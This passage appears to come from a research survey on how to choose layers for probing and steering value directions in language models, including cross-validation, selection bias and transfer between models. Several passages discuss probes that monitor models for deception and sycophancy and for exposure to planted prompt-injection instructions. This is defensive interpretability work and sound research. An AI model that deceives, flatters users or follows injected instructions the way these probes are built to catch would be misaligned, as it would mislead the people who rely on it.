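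Published results suggest that the dimension of the activations may vary across layers differently from the dimension of the value directions. The intrinsic dimension of OLMo-7B's activations has two clear peaks, while the limits on the participation ratio of the directions for six moral foundations in OLMo-2 7B vary by only half a dimension across layers. However, the two results come from different generations of the model and different texts, and noise in the foundation directions could hide a peak.

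The dimension of the value directions might be a better guide than the dimension of the activations, because it at least concerns the values. The best dimension depends on the probe's purpose. A large component common to all the value directions should help a probe detect moral content in general, since every value then moves the activation in a similar way, while well-separated directions should help it tell one value from another.

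We can check this reasoning with the model of a common component plus separate parts. The table uses the same 20 directions as before, with separate parts of length 3, and adds random variation with a standard deviation of 3 along every axis. The last three columns give the AUROC for each task.

| Length of common component | Participation ratio, uncentred | Moral against neutral text, along the common component | One value against another, along the original direction | One value against another, along the difference of their directions |
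|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

As the common component grows, the general detector improves and monitors that use the original directions become less specific. But the layer still contains the information that distinguishes the values, and subtracting one direction from the other recovers it fully. A low uncentred participation ratio is therefore a reason to doubt those monitors, but not to reject the layer.

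The ratio also does not measure the strength of the signal. If every direction in the first row were a third as long and the random variation stayed the same, the participation ratio would still be 16.8, but the AUROC in the last column would fall from 0.84 to 0.63. So a layer could have well-separated directions that are too weak to use. If the common component comes from the style of the texts, a low ratio may mark the layer where style distorts the directions most.

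The layer-selection studies described here do not test these predictions. Cheng et al. and Skean et al. include toxicity among their tasks, but neither extracts a set of value directions. Batra et al. measure only the activations. The foundations study has directions at every layer, but its probes separate moral from neutral text almost perfectly in the 16-layer models, so there is little difference between layers to predict.

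A proper test would need harder texts and several models. At each layer, researchers would compute the participation ratio of the value directions, centred and uncentred, along with the length of each direction relative to the scatter of the activations. They would then measure performance on both tasks using texts from a new source. The ratio would be worth using if it predicted the best layer for each task more accurately than direction length alone or a fixed depth of 60%.

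## How to select a layer for probing

Finding the best layer for a probe requires comparing layers on labelled texts, because neither the dimension of the activations nor that of the value directions reliably identifies that layer. The comparison takes little computing. The harder parts are finding texts that show differences between the layers and avoiding a layer that scored well only by chance.

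### The procedure

1. Choose which tokens to read and how to pool them.
2. Choose the site, which can be the residual stream, the attention module's output or the feed-forward module's output.
3. Set aside test texts, ideally from another source, and leave them untouched until the layer is fixed.
4. Train the same kind of probe at every layer on the remaining texts.
5. Compare the layers by cross-validation, keeping related texts together, and choose one.
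6. Retrain the probe at that layer on all the training texts, and score the test texts once.

The best tokens to probe depend on where the value appears in the text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes. For high stakes, which depend on the whole situation, a difference-in-means probe reached an AUROC of 0.737 on a new dataset when averaging over tokens, against 0.687 when using only the last token. For sycophancy, the last token worked better (0.879 against 0.802) because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word. Researchers should also leave out tokens that reveal the label. In the deception data, the system prompt describes the assistant as "honest" or "deceptive", so the probes read only the assistant's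 answer.

The residual stream is the natural default site, although other sites may do slightly better, as attention outputs did for the 55 kinds of harm. But comparing three sites at 32 layers means choosing among 96 candidates, which makes it more likely that the best score is partly due to chance.

Cross-validation divides the training texts into groups called folds, say five of them. The researcher trains a probe on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. Related texts have to stay in the same fold, because separating them can bias the score in either direction. If several versions of one story have the same label, a probe can use details of the story to classify them, which inflates its score. The two texts in a matched pair have opposite labels, so a probe that has learned to link their topic with one text's label will misclassify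 the other. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) keeps both members of each pair in the same fold, along with all other sentences that share their context.

Any preprocessing parameters must also come from the training folds alone. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes for later events in a story, standardises each coordinate with the training mean and standard deviation and applies the same numbers to the validation and test data. It also selects one layer for several prediction targets, as a researcher probing for several values might, by averaging the validation scores over the targets and taking the layer with the best average.

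### The earliest layer with the highest AUROC

Bajwa and Poesio choose the layer where the difference in means has the highest cross-validated AUROC, or the earliest such layer if there is a tie. They test all 32 layers using five-fold cross-validation, with pairs kept together. For deception, layers 12 and 13 both scored exactly 1.000, so they chose layer 12. They then used that layer for every type of probe, including logistic ones, which slightly favors the difference in means.

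Preferring the earlier layer saves computation when a monitor runs on its own copy of the model, because the run can stop at that layer. But the rule only settles exact ties, which are rare unless the scores are at the ceiling. In the deception data, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, and a difference of at most 0.004 is a poor reason to choose one over another. A common extension in statistics is to take the simplest option within one standard error of the best, which here would mean the earliest layer in that range. We would use this extension for values only after a harder test, because the earliest layers rely most on vocabulary.

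The selected layer can vary widely across data splits even when the layers perform about equally well. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) predicted from the last token of a programming task whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct would solve it. Di Cicco divided the 444 tasks into training and test sets in 50 random ways and chose among layers 29 to 36 by cross-validation inside each training set. This selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and every other layer in at least two. The cross-validated AUROCs of the eight layers differed by only 0.005. Differences this small don't establish that layer 30 is the model's best layer, so a paper should report how often each layer was selected. The two most frequently selected layers were also the lowest two tested, so a better layer may lie below 29.

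### The bias from reporting the best layer

If a researcher scores every layer on the test texts and reports the highest score, that score is too high on average. Each measured AUROC is the true value plus an error, and the maximum tends to come from a layer with a favorable error. For $L$ layers with the same true AUROC, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of any two layers, the expected excess is

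$$m_L\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $m_L$ is the expected maximum of $L$ independent standard normal variables. For 32 layers $m_L$ is 2.07, so independent layers with a standard error of 0.01 give an excess of about 0.02. Searching 96 combinations of layer and site would raise $m_L$ to about 2.5.

Errors at different layers are correlated in practice, because every layer is tested on the same texts and neighbouring layers have similar activations. The table gives our calculations for 32 layers with a true AUROC of 0.9.

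| Test texts of each kind | Standard error | Excess, independent layers | Excess, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| 200 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

The excess is smaller still if one layer is clearly better than the rest, since it then wins whatever the errors are.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured the excess directly in *Character Information in Language Models*. They probed 16 models for properties such as a word's last letter, using 12 layers per model and about 800 examples per task. For each of three test folds, they chose the layer using the other two folds. The highest accuracy over all layers exceeded the accuracy at the chosen layers by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Our formula gives about 0.026 for twelve independent layers with an accuracy near 0.7, so the measured range is consistent with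 correlated layers. The range may be slightly too low because the selection was not fully nested. They acknowledge that the probes used to choose a layer for one fold had trained partly on that fold. The figures are also averages over models, so the excess in a single model could be larger.

The choice of selection data can matter much more in other settings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probes models of brain recordings and compares choosing the layer on test data with choosing it on validation data. Using validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate stage appeared to beat the model's output when chosen on test data but fell behind it by more than 0.01 when chosen on validation data. Claims that middle layers are better are especially prone to this bias, because they compare the best of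 many middle layers with a single last layer.

Nested cross-validation removes the bias when there are too few texts for a separate test set. The researcher holds out one part of the data, chooses the layer by cross-validation within the rest, scores the held-out part once, and repeats this for other parts. Di Cicco's average of 0.881 comes from such a procedure, so it measures the whole process of choosing a layer and training a probe rather than any one layer.

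His published interval of ±0.008 is too narrow as a guide to new tasks, however, because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks. We calculate a standard error of about 0.018 for one test on that many tasks, or an interval of about ±0.035. When Hai and Li treated five repeats of data splitting on pure noise as independent, they found a "significant" signal in 22% to 37% of cases, instead of the intended 5%.

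Reporting the best test score is acceptable if the paper describes it accurately. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) chooses its layers on evaluation data and calls the result a descriptive maximum, not the performance of a selection method. For practical use, it recommends choosing the layer with a small, separate calibration set.

### When every layer scores near 1

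When the contrast is easy, probes may work about equally well at every layer. Hai and Li trained probes for gender, race, religion and age in six models, using pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". At a middle layer, the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. Hai and Li also tested every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, and the AUROC was near 1 at all of them.

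Their explanation starts from the distance $s$ between the means of the two groups, measured in standard deviations along the best direction. For normally distributed groups with equal spread,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC already exceeds 0.997 at $s = 4$, and the measured distances ranged from about 8 to 40. A layer could separate the groups five times as widely as another and receive the same score.

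Differences appeared when only 30% of the sentences mentioned a group and the rest were neutral sentences with random labels. The AUROC at the middle layer fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. In the layer scans, the last layer was never the best, and the best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points. The best layer was 1 or 2 in five of eight cases, which Hai and Li attribute to single words such as "he" carrying the information. The smaller gains may be noise, since we calculate a standard error of about 0.03 for 300 sentences, the size of the study's main mixed sets.

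Dilution with neutral text is also a limited way to compare layers. For a share $\alpha$ of informative sentences, Hai and Li derive the highest possible score as

$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

assuming that neutral texts lie midway between the groups. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts are informative, one is, or neither is. We used the formula to compare three hypothetical layers on an easy contrast, on the same contrast diluted to 30%, and on subtler texts that move the activations only a quarter as far.

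| Distance $s$ on the easy contrast | Easy contrast | Diluted to 30% | Subtler texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 | 0.760 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.961 |

Subtler texts are better than diluted text for choosing a monitor's layer, because scores vary across layers by 0.20 on the subtler texts and by only 0.03 on the diluted set. No layer can score above 0.755 on the diluted set, because no probe can predict random labels. Diluted text is still useful for estimating how a monitor would perform where most text has nothing to do with the value. A subtle text about care might describe someone who quietly changes a plan to spare a friend embarrassment, without using any word for kindness or harm.

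### Harder tests

A dataset from another source is the most informative addition, because it changes the vocabulary, format and style at once. Bajwa and Poesio's results show how much a change of source can matter. The table gives the AUROC of their token-averaged logistic probe at the layer they chose for each behaviour, and its last column gives the layers they chose for steering.

| Behaviour | Probing layer (of 32) | Held-out texts of the same kind | Other datasets | Steering layers |
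|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.974 and 0.706 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.993 | 0.774 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.970 | 0.825 | 6–10 |

The two results for deception differ because the datasets define deception differently. In the training data and in the set with 0.974, honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer and differ only in the instructions before it. In the set with 0.706, the answers differ, as when a student invents a family emergency to excuse late homework. The near-perfect score on text like the training data did not predict the lower score on this set.

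These drops are about ten times the selection bias of 0.02 for 32 independent layers, so how well a layer transfers deserves more attention than differences of a few thousandths in its score on the training texts. Bajwa and Poesio did not compare layers on the new datasets, so we don't know whether another layer would have transferred better. To choose a layer for transfer, a researcher needs texts from one new source to select the layer and texts from another to compute the final score.

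Another useful test is whether the probe separates one value from another. A care probe should score care texts above loyalty texts, as well as above neutral ones. The contrast texts can also include near misses. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who happens to be right. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify these replies. Bajwa and Poesio did not report the score on them separately, so the result may still come partly from detecting agreement. For loyalty, near misses might be texts about teams and families in which nobody's loyalty is at issue.

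Simple baselines show whether a probe needs the model at all. Programming tasks that Qwen solves differ in length from those it fails, and Di Cicco found that prompt length alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657. Removing the part of each coordinate that length predicts lowered his probe's score only from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of the signal did not come from length. Acharya and colleagues tested whether a probe could read a word's last letter when the prompt didn't ask about it. Measured against always guessing the most common answer, the letter seemed half as readable as when the prompt did ask. But the probe did no better than predictors that saw only the word's length and letters.

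Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model also checks whether the shape of the curve over layers comes from training. In the study of brain recordings, the largest advantage of an intermediate stage that remained after proper selection was 0.202. The untrained model had a similar curve, so the advantage came from the architecture, not from training.

Split-half agreement, which measures how stable a direction is, can distinguish between layers that all classify well, and it needs no additional texts. Stability alone is not enough to choose a layer, since a direction for sentence length might be more stable than any direction for care. Among layers that transfer about equally well, we prefer the most stable one, particularly if the researcher also plans to compute cosines between values.

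### Why a good layer for reading can be poor for steering

A probe needs the value to be present in the activations. Steering also needs the rest of the model to respond to it. Let $y$ be some measure of the model's behavior and $g_\ell$ its gradient with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$. Adding a small push of length $\beta$ along the value direction changes the behavior by about

$$\Delta y \approx \beta\, g_\ell^\top \hat v_\ell.$$

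The AUROC depends on how texts spread along $\hat v_\ell$, not on $g_\ell$, so a direction can separate texts perfectly even if pushing activations along it has no effect. This is likely in late layers, because attention has already read the value from the residual stream at earlier layers and few modules remain that a change could affect.

In an informal experiment on human values with OLMo-3-32B, a 64-layer base model, a direction extracted from 135 pairs of more and less considerate responses perfectly separated held-out pairs at all five layers tested (16, 24, 32, 40 and 48). Steering worked cleanly at layer 24 and at moderate strength at layer 32, but had little effect at layers 40 and 48. The steering results are preliminary because blind human ratings of the steered text were still incomplete. Probe accuracy could not have identified layer 24, because all five layers had perfect scores.

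In Bajwa and Poesio's study, the best steering layers come well before the probing layer for high stakes and sycophancy, and overlap with it for deception. Bajwa and Poesio found these layers by asking the model whether the behaviour was present in a transcript and measuring how far steering the transcript's tokens moved its answer from no to yes. They steered one layer at a time by adding the difference in means, scaled to the gap between the group means, and chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. When the steered model wrote replies to prompts from the new datasets, another model's ratings of the behaviour changed little in most conditions. There is therefore stronger evidence that steering at the early layers changes the model's judgment of a transcript than that it changes the model's own behaviour.

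*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 26-fold gap between reading and steering layers for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which processes text, sound and images. Adding a joy direction at layer 27, where probes transferred best to text, raised a classifier's joy score by 0.021, about the same as a random direction. Adding it at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the score by 0.549, but that is steering at four layers rather than one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. Layer 27 is also the last of the model's 28 layers, so no later layer could process the added direction. In one of the study's three models, the order was reversed, with the best steering layer after the best probing layer.

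Steering at several layers may work better partly because the model undoes a change made at only one. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at one layer changed the probe readings there, but the effect faded within a few layers. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the output. This fits ConVA, which steers at many layers. ConVA's threshold for probe accuracy can exclude layers where the value is hard to read, but it can't rank the layers that pass.

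A researcher who wants to steer should therefore run a separate sweep, extracting a new direction at each layer or short block of layers, adding it at comparable strength, and measuring both the behavior and the fluency of the text. Adding a random direction of the same length shows how much any disturbance would change both measurements. As with probing, the final result should come from prompts that were not used to choose the layer.

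### A worked choice among three layers

Suppose a researcher wants to monitor care in a 32-layer model and has narrowed the choice to three layers. The researcher has 200 matched pairs for training and 150 texts of each kind from a second source, and has reserved a third source for the final score. All figures are hypothetical.

| Test | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated AUROC, care against neutral | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
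| Split-half agreement of the direction | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Second source, care against neutral | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Second source, care against loyalty | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Layer 27 has the highest cross-validated AUROC, and layer 10 is the earliest layer within one standard error (about 0.005) of that score. Neither choice is well supported, because the largest difference in AUROC between layers is 0.007. That is only 1.4 standard errors of the difference if the errors at two layers have a correlation of 0.5.

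The second source distinguishes the layers much better. Layer 17 leads layer 27 by 0.07 on care against neutral text, about three standard errors of the difference. Its lead of 0.03 on care against loyalty is only about one standard error, so that test is evidence against layer 10 but doesn't distinguish layer 17 from layer 27. We would choose layer 17, then score it once on the third source. We used the 0.88 in selecting the layer, so it may be too high by up to about 0.01.

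Layer 17 is also the best of the three for computing an effective dimension. Based on split-half agreement, the direction computed from all the pairs has an estimated reliability of 0.96 at layer 17 and 0.84 at layer 10. If the other value directions were equally noisy, noise would shrink the cosines between them by about 4% at layer 17 and 16% at layer 10.

A different purpose could change the choice. If the monitor would only read texts like the training pairs, layer 10 would be good enough and need the least computation. If the researcher wanted to make the model more caring, they could not choose a layer from the four rows alone, and layer 10 might be the best layer to steer even though its probe is the weakest on new texts.

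## How the best layer differs between models

Two rules have been proposed for using a good probing layer in one model to choose one in another. One rule picks the layer at the same fraction of the model's depth, and the other picks the one that is the same number of layers from the end. Both usually work, mainly because probes score almost equally well across a wide band of layers. Steering depends more on the exact layer, and the best layers for steering differ more between models.

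### What a layer number refers to

The same layer number can refer to different places in different papers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, count layers from 0 and read the residual stream after each one, so their layer 14 is the state after 15 layers. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, adds steering vectors before a layer's attention and feed-forward modules, so the same state is the input to layer 15. Some papers leave the convention unclear. Xu numbers the layers from 1 when describing the search, but one of the selected layers is layer 0.

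Relative depth has the same problem. In a 32-layer model, the state after 15 layers has index 14 if one counts from 0. Sadeghi and Becker divide this index by the number of layers, which gives a relative depth of 0.44. Odonnat and colleagues divide by the index of the last layer, which gives 0.45. Counting from 1 and dividing by the number of layers gives 0.47. An error of one layer hardly matters where neighboring layers score about the same, but it can matter for steering. We divide the printed index by the number of layers throughout.

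### A fixed share of the depth

Odonnat and colleagues compared layers in nine language models, three sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Their probes classified text in 24 tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment or news articles by topic. In eight of the nine models, the best place to probe was the output of the normalisation step just before the feed-forward module. This step rescales a copy of the residual stream after the layer's attention module has added its output.

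At this site, the best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The proposed fixed depth of 60% is the average over the nine models. The table gives accuracy in percent, which we averaged over the three sizes in each family.

| Family | Best depth | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalised site, 60% depth | Best layer and module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
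| Qwen3 | About 70% | 56.6 | 57.0 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3 | Near 50% | 58.5 | 58.8 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 | Near 50% | 60.5 | 61.2 | 62.8 | 63.2 |

The difference in best depth between families may well be real, since the three sizes within each family have similar best depths. But all the models were tested on the same 24 tasks, so their errors are not independent. Even if the difference is real, ignoring it has little effect, because the fixed choice scores only about 0.4 percentage points lower on average, and at most 0.7 lower, than the best layer and module for each model.

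The rule works less well in the residual stream, where researchers usually extract value directions. We calculate that the residual stream at 60% depth recovers on average 15% of the gain from the best layer and module, while the best residual-stream layer recovers 39%. In the smallest Llama model, the residual stream was 1.1 points worse at 60% depth than at the last layer.

The effect of changing layers also differs between tasks. Moving from the last layer to 60% depth in the residual stream raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points on the eight sentiment tasks, but lowered it by an average of 1.1 points on the other 16, which include topic classification, legal text and sarcasm (our own grouping and averages). If probing for a value is more like judging sentiment than identifying a topic, 60% depth may work better for values than the overall average suggests.

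### Counting from the last layer

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, argue that the best layer's position is more consistent when measured as distance from the last layer than as a share of the model's depth. They trained probes to detect wrong answers from three sizes of Qwen3 to questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical examinations). The probes read either a token just before the answer or one near its end. The table gives the medians of the best layers.

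| Median for | Share of depth, before the answer | Layers from the end, before the answer | Share of depth, after the answer | Layers from the end, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) | 0.68 | 9 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 0.69 | 11 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers) | 0.83 | 11 | 0.89 | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 0.58 | 15 | 0.68 | 15 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 11 | 0.69 | 9 |
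| MedQA | 0.83 | 9 | 0.89 | 3 |

Before the answer, the median best layers in the three models are 19 of 28, 25 of 36 and 53 of 64. Counting ten layers back from the end gives layers 18, 26 and 54, each within one layer of the median. A fixed depth of 70% gives layer 45 in the largest model, eight layers too early. Both rules fit the smaller models about equally well, so the evidence for counting from the end comes only from the largest model.

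The dataset rows are evidence against the argument. After the answer, the best layer's median distance from the end ranges from 3 to 15 layers across datasets, compared with 7 to 11 across models. The median of 15 for TriviaQA means that at least two of the three models had their best layer 15 or more layers from the end. The median of 3 for MedQA means that at least two had it within three layers of the end. At least one model must be in both groups, so its best layer moved by 12 or more layers when only the questions changed.

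The probes may be detecting something different in each dataset. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe for Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.57. If the signal differs that much between datasets, we have little reason to expect it at a constant distance from the model's last layer.

Some of the best layers behind these medians are also unreliable. On MedQA, the linear probe for Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.514, barely above chance, so its best layer there means little. Each median summarises just three best layers, chosen on 1,000 validation questions. With that many questions, we calculate a standard error of about 0.015 for an AUROC of 0.76, so sampling error could easily change the ranking of neighbouring layers.

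### A plateau for probing and a peak for steering

Sadeghi and Becker compared ten depths, from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the way through the model, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They probed for the truth of an answer, the sentiment of a review, and whether the model could answer a factual question correctly (the concept "unknown"). At each depth they tested six directions, ranging from the difference in means to a classifier that adjusts for the spread within each group, and reported the AUROC of the best one.

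The AUROC for each model and concept varies by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the depth upwards, and by at most 0.028 in the printed figures, but it is as low as 0.65 at one-eighth. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of 0.44 in advance, and its AUROC is at most 0.006 below the best layer's. The 95% confidence intervals of the chosen and best layers overlap in every case.

We used their figures to compare fixed rules. Probing at half depth would lose at most 0.003 against the best layer tested, and probing at a depth of 0.625 would lose at most 0.012. Counting 12 layers back from the end, the closest we could get to Mrykhin and Malykh's rule, would lose at most 0.018. We picked out half depth as the best rule using these same figures, so the comparison favors it. The models also have only 32 or 48 layers, so the comparison doesn't cover 64-layer models, where the rules disagree most.

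Steering for truthfulness works best over a much narrower range of depths. Sadeghi and Becker added the difference in means at each depth and measured how far this shifted the model's preference towards true answers, in nats (units of log-probability).

| Relative depth | Llama: AUROC | Llama: steering | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: steering | Gemma: AUROC | Gemma: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
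| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.916 | 0.196 | 0.894 | 0.125 |
| 0.31 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.932 | 0.269 | 0.927 | 0.246 |
| 0.44 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.961 | 0.600 | 0.968 | 0.561 |
| 0.56 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.965 | 0.289 | 0.964 | 0.046 |
| 0.88 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.945 | 0.136 | 0.949 | 0.033 |

In Llama, the steering effect at a depth of 0.56 is about a quarter of its peak, although the AUROC there is slightly higher than at the layer where steering peaks. Steering strength isn't fully comparable across layers, because Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit for each layer on how much steering could change the model's predictions on neutral text. But in Llama this limit was about 15 times as high at layer 28 as at layer 4, so a tighter limit can't explain the weak effect in late layers.

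The steering effect for sentiment stays high from half depth onwards in Llama, is still rising at the deepest layer tested in Qwen, and peaks at half depth in Gemma. This pattern differs from the one for truthfulness, so a good steering layer for truthfulness may be a poor one for another concept in the same model.

### When a difference between best layers is real

Two models can have different best layers merely because noise picks different winners from the same plateau. Suppose that a layer's true AUROC is lower than the best layer's by $\delta$, and that both measurements have a standard error of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors. For normally distributed errors, the worse layer comes out ahead with probability

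$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right).$$

With 150 texts of each kind and an AUROC of 0.9, $\sigma$ is about 0.018. A layer whose true AUROC is 0.01 lower then scores higher than the better layer 11% of the time if $\rho$ is 0.9 and 29% of the time if $\rho$ is 0.5. A plateau may contain ten or more such layers, so the layer with the highest measured AUROC is often not the best one.

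A more informative comparison is to probe each model at the other's best relative depth and measure how much the score drops. For the concept "unknown" in Sadeghi and Becker's study, the best layer is 28 in Llama and 18 in Qwen, and both models have 32 layers. The score drops by 0.002 for Llama at layer 18 and by 0.005 for Qwen at layer 28. The standard errors are 0.004 to 0.005, so this ten-layer difference doesn't justify using different depths in the two models.

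The best layer for steering towards truthfulness is 10 in Llama and 14 in Qwen. Although these layers are only four apart, steering at the other model's best layer reduces the effect by 27% in Llama and 55% in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker do not give confidence intervals for these effects, but losses this large are probably not just noise.

Two layers can differ in quality even when their confidence intervals overlap. Both layers' scores come from the same texts, so their errors can be correlated, which makes the standard error of the difference much smaller than the separate intervals would imply. For "unknown" in Llama, the chosen layer scores 0.006 below the best one. That gap is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference if the correlation $\rho$ between the two layers' errors is 0.5, and more than three if $\rho$ is 0.9. The gap could be real, though it is too small to matter for most purposes.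 A paper should report the standard error of the difference and the range of layers that score close to the best.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* gives another example of the best layer shifting within a range of layers that perform about equally well. Its probes detect whether the text an agent has just received from a tool contains planted instructions. In Qwen3-8B, the selected layer was 25 for probes trained on English and 34 for probes trained on both English and Chinese, with AUROCs on new English text of 0.975 and 0.972, respectively.

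The layers the study selected also vary widely between models. They include layer 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B, 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, while the other four models peak later. The signal typically spans several neighbouring layers, so part of this variation could be noise in which of several similar layers scored highest. The study also selected the layers using its evaluation data. Testing whether the best depth really differs would require measuring how much probe performance drops when each model is probed at the depth selected for another.

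### Layers used for values and related concepts

The table lists layers that researchers have used for values and related concepts. The studies differ in texts, tokens and methods, so the table can't show how the best layer depends on the model.

| Model | Concept | Layer | Relative depth | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Deception | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | Bajwa and Poesio: highest cross-validated AUROC, earliest if tied |
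| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sycophancy | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | Same rule |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | High stakes | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | Same rule |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B | Truthfulness | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | Sadeghi and Becker: fixed in advance |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | Truthfulness | 21 of 48 | 0.44 | Same rule |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,036 broad concepts | 18, 21, 24 and 25 of 36 | 0.50 to 0.69 | Scherbakov and colleagues: differs by analysis |
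| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,036 broad concepts | 14 and 22 of 32 | 0.44 and 0.69 | Same study: 14 for a steering example, 22 for the main components |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Schwartz's ten values | All with probe accuracy above 90%, except the last five | Up to about 0.8 | Jin and colleagues: for steering |
| OLMo-3-32B | Considerateness | 24 of 64 | 0.38 | Informal experiment: cleanest steering among five layers |

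Most of these layers lie between 0.38 and 0.69 of the model's depth, and those for Llama-3.1-8B alone span that whole range. The concept and the purpose of the analysis therefore seem to affect the best layer at least as much as the model does. The row for deception is the least informative, because many layers scored at or near 1 on those texts.

Scherbakov and colleagues used layer 24 of Qwen3-8B to compare prompt formats, layer 25 for a steering example and layer 18 to follow concepts through long reasoning. To measure how quickly the directions converge, they used the layer with the highest median AUROC over all 1,036 concepts. This rule is sensible for a long list of concepts, but the layer it selects may not be the best one for loyalty or honesty.

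When they searched real conversations and web text for examples of each concept, they ranked texts by high or low readings across the model's middle layers rather than at a single layer. To find a steering layer, they tried every layer in the middle third of each instruction-tuned model at three strengths and found a broad region that worked. This result is averaged over 1,035 pairs of concepts, so it could hide narrow peaks at different depths for individual concepts.

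### Base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models

Xu's study covers 14 language models, more than any other study in this section. It compares seven base models, trained mainly to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Xu steered the models toward one style, explaining by analogy, using the difference in means between requests for an analogy and requests for a literal explanation. Xu tried steering at every layer on 100 prompts, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance to the question and quality of the analogy. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which stays low if any one of them is low.

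| Model | Number of layers | Best layer, base | Best layer, instruction-tuned | Score, base | Score, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2 (0.08) | 9 (0.35) | 1.38 | 3.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 5 (0.12) | 18 (0.43) | 1.36 | 3.90 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 0 (0.00) | 16 (0.35) | 1.88 | 3.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 (0.47) | 11 (0.34) | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 18 (0.64) | 2.57 | 3.23 |
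| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 29 (0.60) | 24 (0.50) | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 45 (0.70) | 25 (0.39) | 2.67 | 3.20 |

No layer steered the Gemma base models meaningfully. A search for the highest score always returns a layer, so the ones it returned for these models (2 and 5) aren't real optima. Instruction tuning therefore did not move Gemma's best layer from 2 to 9 or from 5 to 18.

The score may understate the effect of steering in these models, because the Gemma base models receive only about 1.2 out of 5 for relevance to the question, with or without steering. Even perfect ratings for analogy and fluency would give a harmonic mean of at most 2.4 (our own arithmetic). But steering also appears to have had little effect on a second measure. In the 9B base model, it changed next-token predictions by no more than 0.018 nats at any layer, compared with 0.094 nats at the best layer of the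 tuned version.

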